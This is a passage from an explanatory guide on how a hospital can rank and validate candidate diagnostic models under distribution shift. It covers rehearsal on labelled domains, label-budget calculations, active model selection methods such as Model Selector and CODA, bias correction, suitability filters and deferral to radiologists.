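| The winner comes fifth (Bisht and Agarwal) | The substitute metric weights the wrong genes | The order on source data changes with the metric | Poorer predictions for the genes a drug affects |
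| Stress error rises fourfold (Setinek and colleagues) | Overall error hides the critical region | Source data allow a separate check of stress error | Unreliable stress estimates for a metal part |

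## Checking a ranking before relying on it

A hospital can check its ranking of candidate models before any patient depends on it. The easiest check is to test the ranking method on labelled data from elsewhere, which takes only computing time. Labelling a few dozen of the hospital's own images gives much stronger evidence about which model is best. Finding out whether that model is good enough to use usually takes hundreds more labels.

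### Rehearsing on labelled domains

In a rehearsal, the hospital treats a labelled domain as if it were the target. It needs at least two such domains, for example two of the public X-ray collections. The steps are:

1. Remove near-duplicate and collapsed candidates from the pool.
2. Choose one labelled domain as the stand-in target and hide its labels.
3. Rank the candidates with the chosen rule, using the other domains as the source.
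4. Uncover the labels and record the regret of the rule's choice, the regret of source validation and the average regret of a random pick.
5. Resample the stand-in to every class prior that seems plausible for the real target, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each labelled domain as the stand-in.

The hospital should fix the score, its settings and the metric before it looks at any labels. If it tries dozens of variants and keeps the one with the lowest regret, that variant's regret will probably be higher on the real target. It should also leave out any candidate that was trained on data from the stand-in domain. By that rule, only one of the four blood-cell collections would have been a fair stand-in for testing DinoBloom.

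The hospital can find near-duplicates from the disagreement rates, as described earlier. To find collapsed models, it can check what share of images each candidate assigns to each class. In the three-model example, C calls none of the target images diseased. A good model would also flag almost nobody if the disease were very rare, but C has collapsed, because it also misses every patient with the disease in the source images, where half the images show it. A model that works on the source and collapses only on the target is harder to catch. The hospital can compare the share of target images such a model flags with the disease share that the other candidates imply, or label some of the images that it calls healthy.

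Resampling matters because a rule can work at one class prior and fail at another. The table below gives the regret in accuracy for the three-model example at four disease shares, with each model's error rates and confidence held fixed.

| Disease share | Best model | InfoMax | Nuclear norm | Source accuracy | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | C | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.017 | 0.123 |
| 5% | A | 0.322 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |
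| 10% | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 30% | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 |

InfoMax and the nuclear norm both look faultless at 10% prevalence. At 2%, A's predictions are so uneven that both scores rank B first, a choice that loses almost three times as much as a random pick. A hospital that doesn't know whether its prevalence is nearer 2% or 10% should therefore avoid both scores.

Resampling recreates only label shift. Any other kind of shift must already be present in the stand-in domains, and they may not include the one that matters at the new hospital.

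### A rule learned on one shift and used on another

Nakai and colleagues tested how well the measure that chose best on one altered dataset would choose on another. The datasets were two versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, CIFAR-10-C with corrupted images and CIFAR-10-P with sequences of perturbed ones. They had ten pools of networks and 36 measures for choosing among them, all computed from source data. For each pool, they found which measure had chosen best in the other nine pools on one version, then used it to choose from the held-out pool on the other version.

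The table gives the average regret, scaled as before from 0 (best network) to 1 (worst).

| How they picked the measure | Tested on CIFAR-10-P | Tested on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the other altered version | 0.196 | 0.274 |
| Best on the same altered version | 0.211 | 0.249 |
| Best on unaltered photographs | 0.159 | 0.207 |
| Training cross-entropy, fixed in advance | 0.197 | 0.247 |
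| No measure (random network) | 0.377 | 0.421 |

The rehearsed rule clearly beat a random pick, but it did no better than a measure picked on unaltered photographs. Rehearsing on the right shift didn't help much, which suggests the difference between the two shifts was not the main problem. Nine pools may be too few to tell good measures apart. The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 0.070 to 0.296, so the order of the four non-random rules is uncertain.

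The order of all 36 measures carried over moderately, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.4, so roughly 70% of pairs of measures kept their order. That is enough to discard the worst measures but not to identify the best one.

The test was also easier than a move between hospitals because, according to Nakai and colleagues, both versions were built from Gaussian noise. Even so, the results depended on the architecture. When they learned the rule on CIFAR-10-P, its regret on CIFAR-10-C was 0.102 for one type of network and 0.485 for another. Their regret also concerns the accuracy gap, so it has the drawback already described.

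A sensible policy is to keep source validation as the default and replace it only with a rule that clearly beats it in nearly every rehearsal. With three labelled domains, even three wins are weak evidence, because a rule no better than source validation would beat it in all three by chance about one time in eight.

### How many labels separate two models

A few labels from the new hospital can reveal a concept shift there, which no rehearsal can do. When comparing two models, the hospital should label images from the disagreement set, because only those images affect which model is more accurate.

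A and C disagree on 110 images, and A is right on 80 of them, a share of $p = 0.727$. If the two models were equally accurate, A would be right on half. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (a chance of four in five of detecting the difference), the approximate number of labels is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.980 + 0.374}{0.227}\right)^2 \approx 36.$$

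Among 36 images on which A and C disagree, A should be right on about 26 and C on about 10. If the hospital drew from all 1,000 images instead, the models would disagree on only 11% of the images it labelled, so it would need to label about 330 (36/0.11) to get 36 disagreements.

Telling A from B is far easier. A is right on 310 of the 320 images on which they disagree. If six of those images are labelled, there is an 83% chance that A is right on all six, which is enough for significance at the 5% level. The same six labels would also reveal the label swap described earlier.

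Nearly equal models are harder to rank. Suppose two candidates disagree on 40 of the 1,000 images and split them 23 to 17, as in an earlier example. The formula gives about 350 labels, but there are only 40 disagreements to label. Labelling them all would show the hospital which model did better on these patients, but not which will do better on future ones. It would need nearly 9,000 X-rays to find 350 disagreements. The choice hardly matters, though, because the models differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

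The number of labels needed also grows with the number of comparisons. If the hospital compares a leading candidate with five others and wants to keep the overall risk of error to 5%, it can test each pair at the 1% level. The comparison of A and C then requires 54 labels instead of 36.

The choice of metric can change the number of labels needed much more. If one missed patient counts as much as nine false alarms, A is better than B only if fewer than one in ten of the 320 images show disease. The true figure is one in 32, but showing that it is below one in ten takes about 120 labels instead of six, because the comparison now depends on a rare event.

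However many labels the hospital collects, the radiologist should follow its own definition of the disease and should not see the models' answers. The hospital should fix the number of labels in advance, because testing after every label and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate far above 5%.

### Active model selection

When the pool contains dozens of candidate models, the hospital can't compare every pair. *Active model selection* uses the labels collected so far to decide which image to label next.

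Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, propose a method called Model Selector, which needs only the candidates' predicted labels:

1. Give every candidate the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unlabelled image, work out how these probabilities would change under each possible label.
3. Pick the image whose label would, on average, leave the least uncertainty about which candidate is best.
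4. Obtain its true label.
5. Multiply the probability of each candidate that was right by $1-\epsilon$ and of each that was wrong by $\epsilon$, then rescale so that they add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the labelling budget runs out, and choose the candidate with the most correct answers on the labelled images.

In the three-model example, each model starts with a probability of 0.333. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.4$ and A and B classify the first image as diseased, while C classifies it as healthy. If the image shows disease, the probabilities for A and B rise to 0.375 and the probability for C falls to 0.250. There is no reason to pick any of the 570 images that all three models classify as healthy, because labelling one would multiply all three probabilities by the same factor.

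The value of $\epsilon$ controls how strongly each label affects the method's result. At 0.4, a right answer counts 1.5 times as much as a wrong one. At 0.1, it counts nine times as much, so a few unlucky labels could eliminate the best model. Okanovic and colleagues set $\epsilon$ without true labels. They treat the candidates' most common prediction as the truth or, if there are many classes, draw a label at random from the candidates' predictions. They then keep the value of $\epsilon$ that works best on these invented labels.

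The Model Selector experiments covered 18 pools with more than 1,500 models in total. On the pool where it did best, Model Selector needed 94.15% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the single best model in every repetition of the experiment. For finding a model within one percentage point of the best, the largest reduction was 72%. Model Selector needed more labels than its strongest competitor on three of the 18 pools, including 24% more on Drift, where the candidates had very different training data.

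Kay and colleagues argue that such methods waste information by treating images and candidates as unrelated. If a model misreads one diseased image, it may well misread others. Their method, CODA, keeps a table of error rates for each candidate, as Dawid and Skene's method does:

1. Give every image a provisional label from the candidates' combined predictions, as ensemble validation does.
2. Fill in each candidate's table from the provisional labels, giving them little weight.
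3. Use the tables to compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. Pick the image whose label should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most.
5. Obtain the true label, update every candidate's table and return to step 3.

On over half of 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and on over 80% of the tasks it needed fewer than 100. It had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 tasks.

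The table below shows how much the results varied, using the average regret over the first 100 labels, in percentage points of accuracy. Random sampling here means labelling images drawn from the whole target set and choosing the model with the fewest errors on them.

| Task | Random sampling | Model Selector | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, from paintings to photographs | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
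| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 3.7 | 2.1 | 22.3 |

Both active methods did worse than random sampling on the tissue images, the only medical task in the collection. Model Selector also did worse than random sampling on the satellite and wildlife images.

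Kay and colleagues trace CODA's two worst results to uneven classes combined with biased models. On CoLA, after about 70 labels, CODA chose a model that always gives the same answer, because it estimated the classes to be more balanced than they were. Removing collapsed models like this one beforehand would have prevented that choice. On CivilComments, the most accurate model is right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one, so it may not be a model worth choosing.

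For a hospital with a handful of candidate models, labelling a random sample of the images on which the two leading models disagree is a reasonable compromise. It avoids most of the labels that a sample from all images would waste, and its error rates are known in advance. CODA is more attractive for pools of hundreds of models, if the hospital has removed collapsed models and the classes are not too uneven.

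### From a biased sample to an accuracy

Images chosen for labelling because they separate the candidate models are a biased sample of the hospital's images. Suppose the hospital labels 100 images from the three-model example, drawing heavily on those that separate A from C.

| Group of images | Size | Labels | A right | C right | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B flag, C does not | 110 | 40 | 29 | 11 | 2.75 |
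| Only B flags | 320 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| No model flags | 570 | 40 | 39 | 39 | 14.25 |

The raw accuracies of 87% for A and 69% for C understate both models and make A's lead look like 18 points. To correct this, the hospital weights each label by the number of images it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number of labels drawn from that group. The weighted accuracies are 94% and 89%, close to the true values of 95% and 90%.

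The same principle works when the chance of selection changes after every label. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced the estimator that most later work uses, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). With $N$ images, $M$ labels and $q_m$ for the probability with which the method picked the $m$-th image from those remaining, the estimated loss is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

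where $L_m$ is the model's loss on that image. If every remaining image is equally likely, all weights are 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average. With 1,000 images and 100 labels, a first image picked with five times the average probability gets a weight of 0.28, and one picked with half the average probability gets 1.90.

The correction requires some randomness in how images are chosen. *Active Testing* (2021), which applied LURE to the evaluation of trained models, draws each image at random from a distribution that favours informative ones. Model Selector and CODA always take the image with the top score, so every other image has a selection probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for that. The labels these two methods collect can help to choose a model, but they can't provide an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

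*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that weights also add variance, as the weights for covariate shift did. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a uniform random sample is unbiased too, so an active sample is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate less variable. Whether it does depends on how well the method predicts where the model's errors are.

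*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reduces the variance further by using another model's predictions. For every image, the method computes the loss that the evaluated model would have if the other model's prediction were the true label. Then, for each labelled image, it subtracts the difference between this loss and its average over all images from the real loss. Errors in the predictions do not bias the result, because these differences average to zero over the whole set, so the method is much safer than treating the predictions as true labels. In the paper's tests, it produced narrower confidence intervals and needed substantially fewer labels to reach the intended reliability.

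Testing the winner on a separate random sample also removes the bias that comes from picking the highest score. If 20 candidates all had an accuracy of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 0.87 on 100 labelled images by luck alone.

### Whether the winner is good enough

The hospital should set a minimum performance before it looks at the results. Suppose it requires an accuracy above 0.90. If A's true accuracy is 0.95, labelling about 185 randomly chosen examples gives a one-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of showing that A's accuracy is above 0.90.

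Checking what share of diseased patients a model finds takes more labels than checking its accuracy. Suppose the hospital also requires a model to find more than 70% of diseased patients, and A truly finds 80%. Showing that A meets the requirement takes about 120 diseased patients. At a prevalence of 10%, that means labelling about 1,200 random images, more than the hospital has. Labelling only the images that A flags wouldn't work, because the patients A misses are among the 890 images it doesn't flag. Only 20 of those images show disease, so labelling 100 of them would find about two.

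Checking subgroups multiplies the number of labels needed in the same way. Testing accuracy separately in each of five patient groups takes about 185 labels per group. If the smallest group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample would need about 3,700 images to include 185 from that group, so the hospital should sample each group separately and weight the groups when it computes overall accuracy.

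A method that needed no target labels would be very attractive here. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose one based on a *non-inferiority test*, which asks whether a model is worse than a reference by more than a margin $m$. The reference is the model's own accuracy on labelled source data:

1. Set aside labelled source images that the developer used neither to train nor to test the model.
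2. For each of them, compute signals such as the model's confidence and the entropy of its prediction, and train a logistic regression to predict from these whether the model is right.
3. Apply the regression to the source test images and to the target images, and average the estimated probabilities of a right answer. Call the underlying averages $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$.
4. Test the hypothesis that $\mu_T < \mu_S - m$.
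5. If the test rejects this hypothesis, output "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

The test starts by assuming that the model has become worse by more than is acceptable, so a small sample leads to an "inconclusive" result. This is better than an ordinary test, where a small sample favours deployment because the starting assumption is that nothing has changed.

Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. On the satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3%. But the guarantee requires the logistic regression to be calibrated on the target as well as the source, and they state that this is impossible without assumptions about how the two differ. One helpful assumption is that the target consists of groups already present in the source. They also suggest adjusting the margin and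 checking the model's quality regularly.

In the three-model example, each model's confidence is the same on every image, so the regression can only return the model's source accuracy, and the estimated change is zero for all three. With a margin of 0.05, the filter passes all of them. This is right for A but wrong for B, whose accuracy falls from 0.761 to 0.65, and more target images would only make the wrong answer more certain. C meets the definition of suitability because its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.90, but it never detects a patient. A comparison with source accuracy therefore has to be combined with an absolute minimum accuracy for each class.

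Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much such estimates depend on the assumed cause of a shift. Their model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, partly from how much they listen. In one scenario customers really listen less, and in another a data fault records zero activity for half of them. The table gives the average error of two label-free estimates of the model's F1.

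| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, while the second method assumes that only the recorded values have changed. Each is accurate when its assumption holds. When both had changed, assuming that F1 had stayed the same gave an error of 0.06, which was smaller than either method's. A hospital has the same problem when a laboratory value is suddenly low or missing in many records.

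### What regulators ask for

Medical regulators' rules concern manufacturers more than hospitals choosing among models. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, described several of them in October 2026. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration, describing future changes to a device and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, those changes need no new submission. In the European Union, the medical device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor products after sale, and Article 72 of the AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems, subject to transition periods.

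A hospital can't infer from these provisions how many local labels it needs before first use, or whether a regulator would accept a label-free estimate instead. It should ask the manufacturer and the regulator both questions. Until it has answers, it should treat a proxy score as a reason to test a model, not as evidence that the model is safe.

The same news report describes AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden for deciding whether to release an updated medical model. The possible outcomes are approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review, and rejection. A separate alarm can signal that the model already in use needs attention. The researchers tried AEGIS on models for detecting sepsis and outlining brain tumours. It supports the release decision, but the manufacturer and the regulator still make it. Conditional approval and clinical review are useful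 options for a hospital too, since the evidence will often justify neither full use nor rejection.

### Use, delay, defer or refuse

A hospital that can't tell which of its leading candidates is best could deploy an ensemble of them. The ensemble has to pass the same tests, because it can be less accurate than each of its members. This requires no extra labels, since the hospital can score the ensemble on the same random labelled sample as every other candidate.

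The hospital can also run the winning model on every new X-ray without showing doctors its answers, then compare those answers with the diagnoses that follow. At 100 X-rays a day, collecting 120 diseased patients takes about 12 days if the prevalence is 10%, and four months if it is 1%. Routine diagnoses are selective labels, however, so the hospital should add a random sample of patients whom nobody would otherwise have followed up. If it is still undecided between several models, it can run them all. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi et al., 2020) gives a method for this setting that decides, as each case arrives, whether to request its label.

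*Deferring* means the model handles some images and a radiologist reads the rest. The table compares several ways of dividing the 1,000 images in the three-model example, generously assuming that the radiologist is always right.

| Arrangement | Images the radiologist reads | Missed patients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Radiologist reads what A flags | 110 | 20 | 0 |
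| Radiologist reads where A and B disagree | 320 | 10 | 30 |
| Radiologist reads what B flags | 430 | 10 | 0 |
| No model | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

B is the least accurate of the three models, but it is the only model in the last arrangement that uses one. That arrangement misses half as many patients as A and saves the radiologist more than half of the reading. The best model for working alone may therefore not be the best for working with a radiologist, so the hospital should decide on the arrangement before ranking the candidates.

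Rejecting every candidate is sometimes the right decision. In the blood-cell study, even the best encoder did badly on the Raabin collection, so a better ranking would not have helped. The hospital should also reject every candidate, at least for now, if it can't collect enough labels to test the model on the patients it is most worried about. It can still use the labels it already has to retrain or recalibrate a candidate, but it then has to test the resulting model on different labels.
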